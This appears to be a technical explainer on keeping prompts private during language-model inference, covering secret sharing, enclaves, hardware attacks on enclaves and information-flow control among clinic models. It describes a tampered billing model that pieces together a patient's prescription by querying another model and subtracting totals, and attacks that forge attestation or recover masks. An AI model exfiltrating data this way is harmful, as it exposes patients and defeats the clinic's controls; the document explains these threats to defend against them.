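GELU, the activation function in BERT and GPT-2, shows how the overhead builds up. PUMA approximates it with zero below −4, a cubic polynomial from −4 to −1.95, a degree-six polynomial from −1.95 to 3, and the input itself above 3. The servers must not learn which piece applies, because that would reveal which range the secret input falls in. They therefore run three comparisons, evaluate both polynomials, multiply each piece by a secret 0 or 1, and add the results. The largest error is about 0.014.

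Softmax requires even more steps. The servers find the largest score through repeated comparisons, subtract it from all the scores, compute the exponentials and divide each by their sum. PUMA replaces eˣ with (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings. For x = −1, this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368.

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) found in *FuseFSS* that the nonlinear functions and the rescaling of fractions took up 56% of the time and 54% of the traffic when Sigma, an earlier two-server system, ran BERT-base on 128 tokens.

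### Preparing comparisons in advance

Function secret sharing moves most of this work to a preparation phase before the question arrives. Suppose the servers will need to know whether x is below 8. A dealer picks a random mask, r = 6, and writes a list with one entry for each number u from 0 to 15. The entry is 1 if (u − 6) modulo 16 is below 8, and 0 otherwise. The dealer splits every entry into two shares and gives each server one share of each entry.

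When the question arrives with x = 7 and the mask is r = 6, the servers publish x + r = 13, and each looks up entry 13 in its own column. The two shares add up to 1, because 13 − 6 = 7 is below 8. Neither server learns x, the mask or the result of the comparison, and they exchange messages only once.

For 64-bit numbers, this list would have 2⁶⁴ entries. Function secret sharing replaces it with two short keys. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Mosformer*, define the keys as encoding two functions f₀ and f₁ that satisfy

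f₀(u) + f₁(u) = f(u)

for every input u, where neither key alone reveals f. In the example, f is the list with the mask built in.

Earlier systems used a separately designed protocol for each activation function. FuseFSS uses the same two steps for all of them. One returns the results of all the comparisons a function needs, and the other returns the coefficients of the right polynomial piece. On BERT-base, this cut the time for softmax from 356 to 160 milliseconds. Finding the largest score takes almost half of those 160 milliseconds, and FuseFSS does not speed up that step much.

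The size of a key could also give the servers a hint about the mask, because a mask can split one interval of the list into two, which makes the key longer. Ma and colleagues therefore pad all keys for a function to the same size. In their test of one GELU step, padding raised the time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

The dealer must also be trustworthy, because a dealer that colludes with either server can subtract the masks from the published numbers and read everything.

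### From minutes to seconds

In 2023, PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters under multi-party computation, at around five minutes per token. It was somewhat faster in the detailed results, where LLaMA-7B took 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of traffic to generate the first token from an eight-token prompt, and another 164 seconds to generate the second. The output matched the unprotected model's.

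FuseFSS and Sigma are much faster because they use graphics cards and prepare their keys in advance. The table shows the resources needed for one pass through the model, with one card per server. Each cell lists Sigma first, then FuseFSS.

| Model and input length | Online time | Online traffic | Key size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | 1.61 s, 1.15 s | 1.06 GB, 0.89 GB | 18 GB, 14 GB |
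| GPT-2, 128 tokens | 1.42 s, 1.07 s | 0.89 GB, 0.78 GB | 15 GB, 12 GB |
| LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 10.9 s, 8.9 s | – | 146 GB, 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 12.5 s, 10.6 s | – | 175 GB, 160 GB |

These times are far below those for homomorphic encryption. TurboFHE took 85 seconds to process 128 tokens with a similar model on one card of the same type. But the online times exclude preparation. FuseFSS took another 6.6 seconds to generate the keys for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the servers must then receive and store 160 GB of keys. They must discard these keys after a single use, whereas a homomorphic client sends its 10 to 50 GB of keys once for all its prompts.

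If each later token took another full pass, a 100-token answer would need about 18 minutes and 16 terabytes of keys. Caching attention keys and values between tokens would reduce both. The clinic could avoid trusting a dealer by preparing the dealer's keys on its own tablet, but uploading 160 GB over the 20-megabit-per-second link assumed earlier would take almost 18 hours for one question.

### Slow links and extra servers

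The client's connection is rarely the bottleneck if both servers are in data centres. With 64-bit numbers, each share of the nurse's 20-token question is 0.66 MB, so the tablet can upload both in about half a second, compared with 12 seconds for the encrypted version.

The link between the servers matters much more. Ma and colleagues estimate times on slower networks by adding the computing time, the transfer time in both directions, and one delay for each round of messages. For BERT-base, which has a small fraction of Llama's parameters, they project 9.9 seconds on a wide-area network with a delay of 4 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 400 MB per second, 160 times that of the clinic's link. Their figures imply about 1,100 rounds. With one server in the clinic and one in the cloud, connected at 20 megabits per second with a delay of 20 milliseconds, the same formula gives about 12 minutes,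 nearly all of it transfer time.

On faster links, delay can matter more than bandwidth. In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) ran two image-recognition models, LeNet and the larger ResNet-18, on three rented servers and varied only the servers' locations.

| Location of the servers | Round-trip delay | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 0.3 s | 6.2 s |
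| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.2 ms | 0.6 s | 7.1 s |
| London, Paris, Stockholm | 6–32 ms | 9.1 s | 44 s |
| Seoul and Stockholm | 250 ms | 73 s | 310 s |
| South Africa, Sweden, South Korea | 170–295 ms | 84 s | 366 s |

In each of the last three rows, LeNet takes 283 to 291 times as long as the longest delay. The servers therefore seem to spend nearly all their time waiting for one message after another, and faster processors would hardly help. Language models have more layers and need more rounds. At a delay of 50 milliseconds, which is plausible on a mobile network, the 1,100 rounds for BERT-base would add 55 seconds of waiting.

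More servers also slow the computation. Seo and colleagues ran a small image model with two to five parties on a single laptop, which eliminated network delay. The model took 0.47 seconds with two parties, 1.2 with three, 1.8 with four and 3.3 with five, compared with half a millisecond without protection. They attribute the increase to the protocol rather than to competition for the laptop's processor, though a test on separate machines would settle this. Because the model is small, the trend is more useful than the absolute times.

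### How many servers may collude

A system's collusion threshold is the largest number of servers that can pool their data without learning the secret. The simple sharing above requires every share to recover the secret, so its threshold is one less than the number of servers. Seo and colleagues use this kind of sharing, so four colluding servers out of five would learn nothing. Cryptographers call this security against a dishonest majority, because it holds even if half or more of the servers are compromised. Two-server systems such as FuseFSS are also in this category, since one compromised server is half of the total.

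Other systems need an honest majority, meaning fewer than half of the servers are compromised. PUMA splits each secret into three shares and gives each server a different pair of them. Each server lacks one share, but any two together have all three. In return, the servers can multiply secrets without a Beaver triple, because for each product of two shares, some server has both.

A third server can make a system safer or less safe, depending on how many servers an attacker must compromise. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. An attacker would obtain both shares in a two-server system with a probability of 0.01%. With PUMA's sharing, an attacker needs only two of the three servers, so the probability is about 0.03%. If the attacker needed all three, it would be 0.0001%.

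### When separate servers fail together

Those figures depend on the servers being independent. According to *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), the fundamental assumption of multi-party computation is that separate, non-colluding entities run the nodes. The mathematics cannot establish whether a deployment meets this requirement.

The assumption fails if both hosts have the same owner, as in the earlier case of the clinic's patient codes. An administrator with access to both machines can add the 12 to the 11.

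Two unrelated companies may also rent their servers from the same cloud supplier. Even if both companies honour their contracts, the supplier, or an intruder who takes over its management system, may be able to read the memory of both machines. A court could order the supplier to hand over the data without involving either company. The published tests each used a single supplier, Alibaba Cloud for PUMA and Amazon for Seo and colleagues. That does not affect their measurements, but avoiding a shared supplier is difficult in practice because secret sharing is fastest when the servers are close together, and neighbouring machines often share a supplier, a building and a legal system.

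Even servers with different owners and suppliers may run the same software. If it has a flaw, an attacker can break into both in the same way, without any cooperation between the operators. If the chance of such a flaw being exploited is 0.5%, the probability of losing both shares in the example above rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%, and a third server with the same software would barely reduce it. Different operating systems and independently written programs would help, but two implementations of such a complicated protocol are expensive to maintain.

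If the servers keep their shares, an attacker can break into them at different times, copying A's shares this year and B's next year. The servers should therefore delete their shares as soon as the answer is complete, although the client can't verify that they have.

The non-collusion assumption is most convincing when the client holds one of the shares itself. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-party design in which one party holds the private input and the other holds the model. The clinic will not collude against itself, so it no longer has to trust a second company. But its own machine then has to take part in every step of the protocol, over its own link. When Ma and colleagues ran BumbleBee on ordinary processors, BERT took 290 seconds for 128 tokens. Zhu and colleagues report that their own two-party design, which does the matrix multiplications under homomorphic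 encryption, has 2.1 times lower latency than BumbleBee.

Zhou and colleagues found that none of the cryptographic protections against a provider work without the provider's cooperation, so a clinic cannot set them up alone. If the protocol uses two outside servers, the clinic needs two independent providers that both agree to run it.

### Servers that alter their messages

All the guarantees so far assume honest-but-curious servers. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, calls this the common assumption and notes that existing systems resist malicious servers less well. Its example is a server that refuses to send data, which stops the inference but reveals nothing. A server that sends altered data can do more harm.

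In the multiplication above, suppose server B adds 1 to its part of the published x − a. Both servers then use 5 instead of 4, and the product becomes xy + y, which is 8 instead of 3. The nurse might receive a wrong answer. The error equals the secret y, so there would be no error if y were 0. As with homomorphic encryption, B learns something about y if the tablet visibly reacts to a faulty result.

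Protocols secure against malicious parties detect such changes. One common method gives each secret x a tag, k · x, where k is a random key that none of the servers knows. The servers hold shares of both x and its tag. A server that changes x by 1 would also have to change the tag by k, which it can't do reliably without knowing k. If the final check of the tags fails, the servers stop without releasing the result. A malicious server can therefore still block the inference, but it can't pass off a wrong result as correct.

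These checks used to make language models much slower. Cheng and colleagues report that Privformer, an earlier three-server system with malicious security, is about five times slower than Ditto, which assumes honest-but-curious servers. Comparisons account for about half of Privformer's time on a local network and more than 80% on a wide-area one.

Mosformer reduces this overhead with function secret sharing. Each server prepares comparison keys for the other two, which check that the keys are well formed, so the system needs no trusted dealer. Each pair of servers then carries out the comparison. At most one server may be malicious, so at least one pair is honest and the final check exposes any disagreement. On a small transformer with the original 2017 design, Mosformer took 18 seconds on a local network and sent 1.5 GB, compared with 96 seconds and 6.4 GB for Privformer. On a wide-area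 network, Mosformer took 52 seconds and Privformer took 216.

Cheng and colleagues also report that Mosformer runs BERT and GPT-2 between 1.2 and 9 times faster than several systems without malicious security. The comparison covers only online time, so it leaves out any overhead that the extra security adds during preparation. In a separate test of 100,000 table lookups, Mosformer spent 1.4 seconds on preparation and 0.3 seconds online, and about four-fifths of the traffic was in the preparation phase. Part of Mosformer's speed comes from using fewer bits for some steps. This lowered BERT's accuracy on a question-matching task from 90.2% to 89.1%, while the unprotected model scored 90.6%.

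With only two servers, there is no honest pair to rely on if one cheats. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues described maliciously secure two-party inference for transformers as an open problem. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Shark, a 2025 system, as the state of the art for two-party machine learning in general, and presents a new maliciously secure method for comparisons. FuseFSS does not yet protect against malicious servers, so its 10.6 seconds apply only to servers that follow the protocol.

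With many servers, traffic becomes the main obstacle. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SMASH* that in earlier maliciously secure systems, the traffic for nonlinear functions grows with the square of the number of servers, so going from three servers to nine would multiply it by nine. In SMASH, it grows in proportion to the number of servers, so the same change would only triple it. In their tests, SMASH ran up to 18.9 times faster than existing frameworks with the same level of security.

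Security against malicious servers does not increase the number of colluding servers a protocol can tolerate. Two Mosformer servers that pool their shares can read the question even if they follow the protocol exactly. The checks also don't detect tampered weights, because the servers would compute correctly with them and every tag would be valid.

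## Running the model inside trusted hardware

With an enclave, the processor decrypts the prompt and computes on the unencrypted data, and its circuits stop the rest of the machine from reading that data. Language models run at close to full speed this way. They run far slower under homomorphic encryption or secret sharing, which keep the prompt unreadable throughout the computation. But an enclave requires the client to trust the chip's maker and anyone who can open the machine's case.

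### One session with an enclave

The processor blocks all outside software, including the operating system, from reading an enclave's memory, and encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to the memory chips. An enclave holds a single program in Intel's SGX, but in Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA it holds a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

Attestation lets the client check what is running before it sends any data. Each processor derives a signing key from a built-in secret, and the maker issues a certificate for that key. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the loaded software, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.

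1. The tablet sends the server a fresh random number and asks for a report.
2. The enclave generates a public number for agreeing a key. The processor signs a report that contains the software's hash, the firmware version, the tablet's random number and the enclave's public number.
3. The tablet checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the software the clinic approved. The random number shows that the report is new.
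4. The tablet and the enclave agree on a secret session key.
5. The tablet encrypts the question with this key. The host passes the ciphertext to the enclave, which decrypts it, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

Two machines can agree on a key through a host that reads every message. For example, the tablet and the enclave both calculate modulo 23 and start from 5. The tablet picks the secret 4 and sends 5⁴ = 625, which is 4 modulo 23. The enclave picks the secret 3 and sends 5³ = 125, which is 10. The tablet then calculates 10⁴, the enclave calculates 4³, and both get 18. The host sees only the 4 and the 10, and with numbers of realistic size it could not work out the key. If the host replaced the enclave's 10 with its own number, the tablet would notice because the signed report contains the 10.

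If the model runs on a graphics card, the card needs its own protected mode and its own report. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the client checks both reports together and that the card releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. But on servers with several linked cards, according to Yin and Wang (2026) in *The Serialized Bridge*, the host runs the software that controls the links, and the client cannot yet verify that software or its routing tables.

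### Whom the enclave keeps out

The enclave keeps out the machine's operator, its operating system, the hypervisor that manages its virtual machines, and other customers' programs. They can still observe ciphertext, the size and timing of messages, and how long the processor is busy. The operator can also switch the machine off.

The enclave does not protect the prompt from software running inside it, and the model can read the whole prompt. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that SGX needs only a minimal operating layer inside the enclave, while TDX requires the client to trust a full operating system and its services. A flaw in any of that software could expose the prompt.

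Even sound software can leak secrets through its effects on the hardware. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, cite studies in which researchers inferred secrets from cache timing, memory access patterns and power consumption. Their design, like most designs for private inference in enclaves, assumes that such leaks do not occur.

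### What it costs

The table shows how much throughput language models lost in tests from 2025 and 2026, compared with the same hardware without protection.

| Hardware | Source | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | Chrapek and colleagues | 5–6% |
| Intel TDX, one processor | Chrapek and colleagues | 6–11% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | Chrapek and colleagues | 12–24% |
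| Nvidia H100 | Chrapek and colleagues | 4–8% |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | Yin and Wang | about 10% |
| Nvidia B300 | Yin and Wang | 13–27% |
| Nvidia B200, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | 1–3% |
| Nvidia B200, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 30–40% |

Both papers trace the loss on the newest cards to traffic between the processor and the card, although their results look contradictory. The card itself computes at full speed. On the B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed, while a single program could move data to the card at only a fifth of the usual rate. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the card takes at least 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. Their test program issued about 181 commands per token and took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When they recorded the commands once and sent them as a single batch, the program took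 only 1.04 times as long. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on one workload by changing one scheduling setting.

Both papers come from companies that work on confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Still, independent figures for the H100 are in the same range. Attestation adds little to these losses. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that checking the processor and the card did not slow an 8-billion-parameter Llama model any more than the protected virtual machine already had.

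A clinic that sends one question at a time would probably see a loss near the upper end of the range, because it doesn't spread the fixed delay per command across a batch of requests. At a 40% loss, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take about eight, whereas the homomorphic systems described earlier would need hours.

The clinic may not need a graphics card. Chrapek and colleagues ran protected Llama 2 models on one server processor, and the models produced each token in well under 200 milliseconds, which is faster than most people read. For small batches and short inputs, renting a protected graphics card could cost up to twice as much per token as using the processor.

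### Which edge devices have enclaves

Enclaves on phones and tablets are far too small for a language model. The memory figures below come from Saini and colleagues. Sakurai (2026) reports in *TEE Anchor* that SGX is discontinued on consumer processors and that no production hardware with Arm CCA was available.

| Technology | Typical device | Protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | Phones and tablets | 16–64 MB |
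| Intel SGX for consumers, discontinued | Older PCs | About 128 MB |
| Intel SGX and TDX | Servers | Gigabytes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Servers | Gigabytes |
| Arm CCA, not yet in production hardware | Future Arm devices | Gigabytes |

A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 GB even with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so the tablet can act only as the client. A server in the clinic's back room could run the model if it has a recent Intel or AMD server processor. It could also use an RTX Pro 6000, whose 96 GB of memory would hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The consumer graphics cards in most small offices have no protected mode.

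### Letting an ordinary card do the multiplication

Partial shielding is meant for machines with a small enclave and an unprotected graphics card. The enclave adds a secret random mask r to each activation x, and the card multiplies the masked activation by the weights W. The enclave then subtracts the mask's effect:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx.

For example, if the activation is (2, 5) and the weight matrix has rows (1, 4) and (3, 2), the correct result is (22, 16). The enclave, calculating modulo 100, picks the mask (61, 38), adds it to the activation, and sends the card (63, 43). The card multiplies this by the weights and returns (35, 75). The enclave then subtracts the mask's own product with the weights, (13, 59), to get (22, 16).

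This is two-party secret sharing. The card holds one share and the enclave holds the other, so (63, 43) reveals nothing to the card. The guarantee requires a fresh, uniformly random mask every time.

The identity works only for multiplication by known weights, so activation functions and attention must again be handled separately. The simplest solution is to do these steps inside the enclave, but data then crosses between the enclave and the card many times per token.

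In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) split a Llama 2 model between an SGX enclave and an RTX 4090 GPU, and masked the values that moved between them. They used a four-layer version of the model with a 300-token input and one request at a time.

| Where the model ran | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card only | 57 ms | 17.4 |
| SecureInfer | 123 ms | 8.4 |
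| Enclave only | 564 ms | 1.8 |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times as fast as the enclave alone and about half as fast as the graphics card alone. A full Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so its absolute speed would be much lower. The test machine had a Core i9-14900KF, from a generation of desktop processors without SGX, so the enclave timings may come from a software simulation and need confirmation on other hardware.

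SecureInfer is designed to stop a device's owner from stealing the model, so it would not protect the nurse's question. Ordinary software outside the enclave handles the input and output, so the owner can read both. The paper is also inconsistent about where the nonlinear functions run. The abstract puts them inside the enclave, but the list of components assigns one of them, SiLU, to the card. To compute SiLU correctly, the card would need unmasked activations, which an attacker could invert. A version that protected prompts would have to keep the text, the embeddings, the nonlinear functions and the choice of each token inside the enclave.

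### Why each mask must be new

Calculating Wr takes as much work as calculating Wx, so an enclave that calculates Wr for every activation saves no work by using the card. Saini and colleagues measured this on Llama-3-8B, with masks for one large matrix in each layer. With fresh masks, the model took 187 seconds to produce the first token for a 128-token prompt.

The tempting shortcut is to store a few masks along with their products and combine them at random. If the enclave has stored n₁ to n₁₀ and their products with W, it can pick random coefficients α₁ to α₁₀ and use

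r = α₁n₁ + … + α₁₀n₁₀.

The matching combination of stored products gives Wr with very little computation. This cut the time to the first token to 3.6 seconds, but it breaks the security guarantee.

The flaw is easiest to see with a single stored mask, (3, 1), and arithmetic modulo 101. The enclave multiplies this mask by a new random number each time. For the activation (2, 5), the multipliers 20 and 50 give these values:

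| Multiplier | Mask | What the card receives | First number minus three times the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (60, 20) | (62, 25) | −13 |
| 50 | (49, 50) | (51, 55) | −13 |

The masked activations look unrelated, but the last column is the same in every row because the first number of every mask is three times the second. The calculation therefore cancels the mask and leaves 2 − 3 × 5 = −13, which depends only on the activation.

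An attacker can learn the masks' pattern by submitting inputs with known activations and subtracting those activations from what the card receives. With ten stored masks, about ten samples are enough. The attack failed completely with fewer than ten and always succeeded once the samples covered all ten masks. Saini and colleagues used it to recover the secret permutations that protected a company's weights. Recovering them took 6.2 minutes for one layer of Llama-3-8B and 101 minutes for one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model. Storing more masks lengthened the attack only in proportion to their number, and using a random subset each time did not prevent it.

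Saini and colleagues targeted the model, but the same flaw would expose prompts. In the matrix they studied, each activation has 14,336 numbers, and ten masks leave 14,326 independent combinations of those numbers unaffected. A host with an open model could calculate these combinations for each possible token and look for a match. This follows from the algebra, though they did not test it.

Reused masks also weaken checks on the card's work. Soter, an earlier system, adds test inputs with known results to the real data to detect incorrect output from the card. It builds the tests from ten stored inputs, so an attacker can recognise the tests, return correct results for them and tamper with everything else.

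A safe alternative is for the enclave to prepare masks and their products while the machine is idle, such as at night when the clinic is closed, and use each pair once. The enclave would still do all the multiplications itself. It could encrypt the pairs and store them on an ordinary disk. At the dimensions above, a pair takes up about 74 KB per layer, or 2.4 MB per token for 32 layers.

The mixing scheme in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, described earlier, also avoids reusing secrets. It is meant for data centres that have a few protected cards and many ordinary ones. The extra computation was 20–30% in a small benchmark, but in a working prototype, moving the data took up most of the total time. GELO also keeps the model's first few layers and its last one on the protected card.

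### When the attacker can open the case

All these designs assume that the enclave is secure. In 2025, researchers defeated that security at low cost by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory modules and their slots. Server processors encrypt the data on this connection, but they do so deterministically. As Sakurai explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker who recognises repeated ciphertexts can gradually work out what some of them stand for.

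Enclaves on older PCs did not have this weakness, because they encrypted data differently on every write. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of this feature on servers to the need to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. The move to servers also removed protection against attackers who replay old data.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it affects |
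|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Brief physical access and a board costing under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access, control of the operating system and equipment costing under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with newer DDR5 memory |
| BadFuse, 2026 | Control of the machine's software and firmware, but no physical access | SEV-SNP on AMD's EPYC Milan processors |

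According to Intel (2025), the two earlier attacks differ in that WireTap's interposer only observes memory traffic, while Battering RAM's redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can read and write protected data. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the attack leaves no trace and maintenance staff could carry it out. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how WireTap extracts the key that signs SGX reports. TEE.fail also requires the attacker to control the operating system kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but a dishonest operator already does.

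A stolen signing key does more damage than a leaked prompt, because the attacker can use it to sign false attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to pass attestation while running programs with no protection. They also presented a report from another computer's Nvidia card as if it came from their own machine. In such an attack, the nurse's tablet would complete every check, encrypt the question and send it to the attacker.

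Intel and AMD do not plan to protect current processors against these physical attacks. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update cannot change how the processor encrypts memory.

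The 2026 attack shows that forging reports does not always require physical access. AMD derives a processor's signing key from a secret seed by hashing it repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. Firmware version 3 might receive the seed after 252 hashes and version 4 after 251. Nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who breaks version 3 cannot calculate the key for version 4. Shen and Qin (2026) bypassed this protection in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* by extracting the original seed. They loaded outdated firmware with a known flaw and exploited missing write protection on the processor's permanent settings. With the seed, an attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw. They demonstrated the attack only on the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

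How much these attacks matter depends on where the machine is. A large data centre has guards, cameras and locked cages, but its maintenance staff may have physical access to the machines. A server in a clinic's back room may be protected only by a door. *Petals* volunteers own their machines, so nothing would stop them from opening the case. An enclave therefore offers the least protection on a stranger's edge device, where the client needs it most. It is still useful on the clinic's own server, because an intruder who breaks in over the internet cannot install an interposer.

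Memory encryption still matters on such a server. *YAVIN* (2026) lists bus probing and cold-boot extraction (reading the memory chips soon after a restart) among the risks to data outside the processor. Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that the next generation would do so, but Yin and Wang describe the memory of protected Nvidia cards as isolated from other software rather than encrypted. Isolation stops a malicious operating system from reading the memory, but it does not stop someone from physically probing it.

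### Checking who guards the machine

Since physical access is the problem, some designs let the client check who manages a machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs the unique identifier of every processor it guards. The client checks the ordinary report, then looks for the processor's identifier in the organisation's certificate. An attacker with a stolen key can forge reports only for the processor the key came from, and the organisation has not signed that processor's identifier. The check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar mechanisms for their own processors, although AMD's is mainly for cloud providers.

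A hospital group could sign its own servers this way, and its tablets could refuse all others. The certificate only shows that the group claims to guard the machine, and an intruder could still have had physical access to it. It also does not stop an attack like BadFuse on a listed machine, because the forged reports would carry an approved identifier until the group revoked it. For a network of anonymous volunteers, no organisation could truthfully sign the list.

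### A tampered model in a sound enclave

Sound hardware does not help if an attacker tampered with the model before the clinic downloaded it. Attestation identifies the model but does not prove that it is harmless. Zhou and colleagues treat the provider and someone who plants a backdoor in a model as separate adversaries, and an enclave protects against only the provider. Liu and colleagues classify enclaves as perimeter defences, which do little about a rogue model already inside.

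The attestation report may not prove which model is running, because it covers the software that the processor measured at launch, and a program often loads the weights from disk afterwards. The approved program therefore has to check the weights' hash before using them. Gramine, the software that Chrapek and colleagues used with SGX, takes a list of trusted files for this check. With TDX, users have to set up the file protection themselves.

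The clinic should then limit where the model's output can go. The program around the model should encrypt every answer with the tablet's session key, give the model no tools or network access, and keep other customers' requests out of the same batch. It should also pad answers to a fixed length and send them at fixed times, because the host can observe both. A name hidden in the model's wording then reaches only the nurse's tablet, though anything that passes the answer on needs its own restrictions.

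Unlike with homomorphic encryption, the prompt's secrecy depends on that program, so someone the clinic trusts has to review it. A reviewer can feasibly check a small program, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading billions of weights.

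## Limiting which models may read, keep and pass on data

An enclave hides the prompt from the machine's operator, but the model inside must read it to check for drug interactions. The clinic can still decide which parts of the data each model reads, how long the model keeps them and where it may send them.

Suppose the clinic uses three models that run on different companies' machines and exchange text messages. A triage model reads the nurse's notes and judges how urgent a case is, a pharmacy model checks drugs for interactions, and a billing model prepares the invoice. An attacker has tampered with the billing model.

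### How one model gets data from another

The billing model has Marta Lindqvist's name and patient number but not her prescriptions. It can query the pharmacy model for the medicines to list on the invoice for patient 4417, and the pharmacy model may well return them because the request looks routine. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a maintenance model requests context from a building-usage model and receives energy data about individual users that it is not authorized to see.

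A pharmacy model that refuses to discuss individual patients may still give out totals:

| The billing model asks | The pharmacy model answers |
|---|---|
| How many patients with numbers up to 4416 take sertraline? | 37 |
| How many patients with numbers up to 4417 take sertraline? | 38 |

Each total is harmless alone, but the difference between them shows that patient 4417 takes sertraline, and the billing model can identify that patient. The combined answers can break the clinic's rules even when every model follows its own. Liu and colleagues cite research in which carefully planned series of prompts pieced together partial answers from several models to extract sensitive information spread across them.

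### Least privilege and information-flow control

Least privilege means giving each component only the data and powers that its current task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. It is one of the principles of zero trust, an approach that checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. For the clinic, it could look like this:

| Data | Triage | Pharmacy | Billing |
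|---|---|---|---|
| Name and insurance number | No | No | Yes |
| Symptoms | Yes | No | No |
| Current drugs | Yes | Yes | No |

A program outside the models should enforce these permissions. Liu and colleagues cite a test of 16 models on 40 business scenarios, in which even GPT-4.1 judged only 27% of the complex permission cases correctly. Newer models may judge permissions more accurately, but a tampered model can still ignore them.

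The permissions above control what the clinic sends to each model, but not what the models send each other. Information-flow control covers those messages too. It attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label over to everything computed from that data. In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, a label can be the set of permitted readers. If a program combines x and y, only those who may read both may read the result:

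L(x, y) = L(x) ∩ L(y).

In the clinic, the nurse and the triage model may read the symptoms, and both of them and the pharmacy model may read the drug list. Only the nurse and the triage model may therefore read a summary of the symptoms and the drug list. Only the nurse may read a sentence that combines Marta's name with her prescription, because no model may read both. The pharmacy model's totals come from the patients' drug lists, which the billing model may not read, so it may not read the totals either. The subtraction trick therefore fails at the first question.

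Because it is hard to tell which part of a model's input influenced each word of its output, the safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the triage model has read the symptoms, it can no longer send the pharmacy model anything, even the drug list, so the clinic's own program has to send that list straight from the patient's record. This is less convenient, but it prevents a tampered triage model from slipping a symptom into the message.

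Some data must cross these boundaries. The invoice needs the price of the drugs, which depends on the drug list, so the clinic must make an exception, known as declassification. The exception should release as little as possible, such as one total instead of an itemised list. Costa and colleagues also let the rules depend on the format of an answer, because a yes or no can carry much less information than free text. But eight yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 256 drugs, so an exception should limit the number of answers as well as their size.

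### Encrypting records for particular roles

Permissions enforced by a program protect a record only while that program controls access to it. Attribute-based encryption builds the permission into the encrypted record itself. An authority gives each model a secret key tied to attributes such as its role. The clinic encrypts each record under a policy, and only a key with the right attributes can open it. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind for networks of language models, by Xiao and colleagues, and give this example of a policy:

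role = doctor AND clearance = high.

The AND can work like the secret sharing described earlier. Suppose the number 7 unlocks the record. The clinic splits it into the same shares as before, 12 and 11, and locks the 12 with "role = doctor" and the 11 with "clearance = high". A model with only one of these attributes gets one share, which reveals nothing about the 7. For an OR, the clinic would lock one copy of the 7 with each attribute. Real schemes also build a different random number into each model's key, so a doctor model with low clearance and an accountant model with high clearance can't combine their keys to open the record.

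The clinic can leave such records on a server it does not trust, but it must trust the authority, which can create a key for any attributes. A policy such as "role = psychiatrist" can also reveal something about the patient even while the record stays encrypted. The scheme by Xiao and colleagues therefore hides the policies too.

The encryption cannot control what a model does with a record after opening it. If a model receives a valid key on Monday, an attacker takes over the model on Wednesday, and the clinic notices and revokes the key on Friday, the revocation does not protect the records the model has already opened.

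| Record | Can the attacker read it after Friday? |
|---|---|
| Opened by the model since Wednesday | Yes, from the attacker's own copy |
| Opened on Monday or Tuesday | Yes, if the model or its host had kept the text |
| Copied in encrypted form before Friday, but not yet opened | Yes, because the old key still fits the old copy |
| Held only on the clinic's server | No, if the server re-encrypts it or refuses to release it |
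| Created after Friday | No, if the clinic encrypts it so that the old key does not fit |

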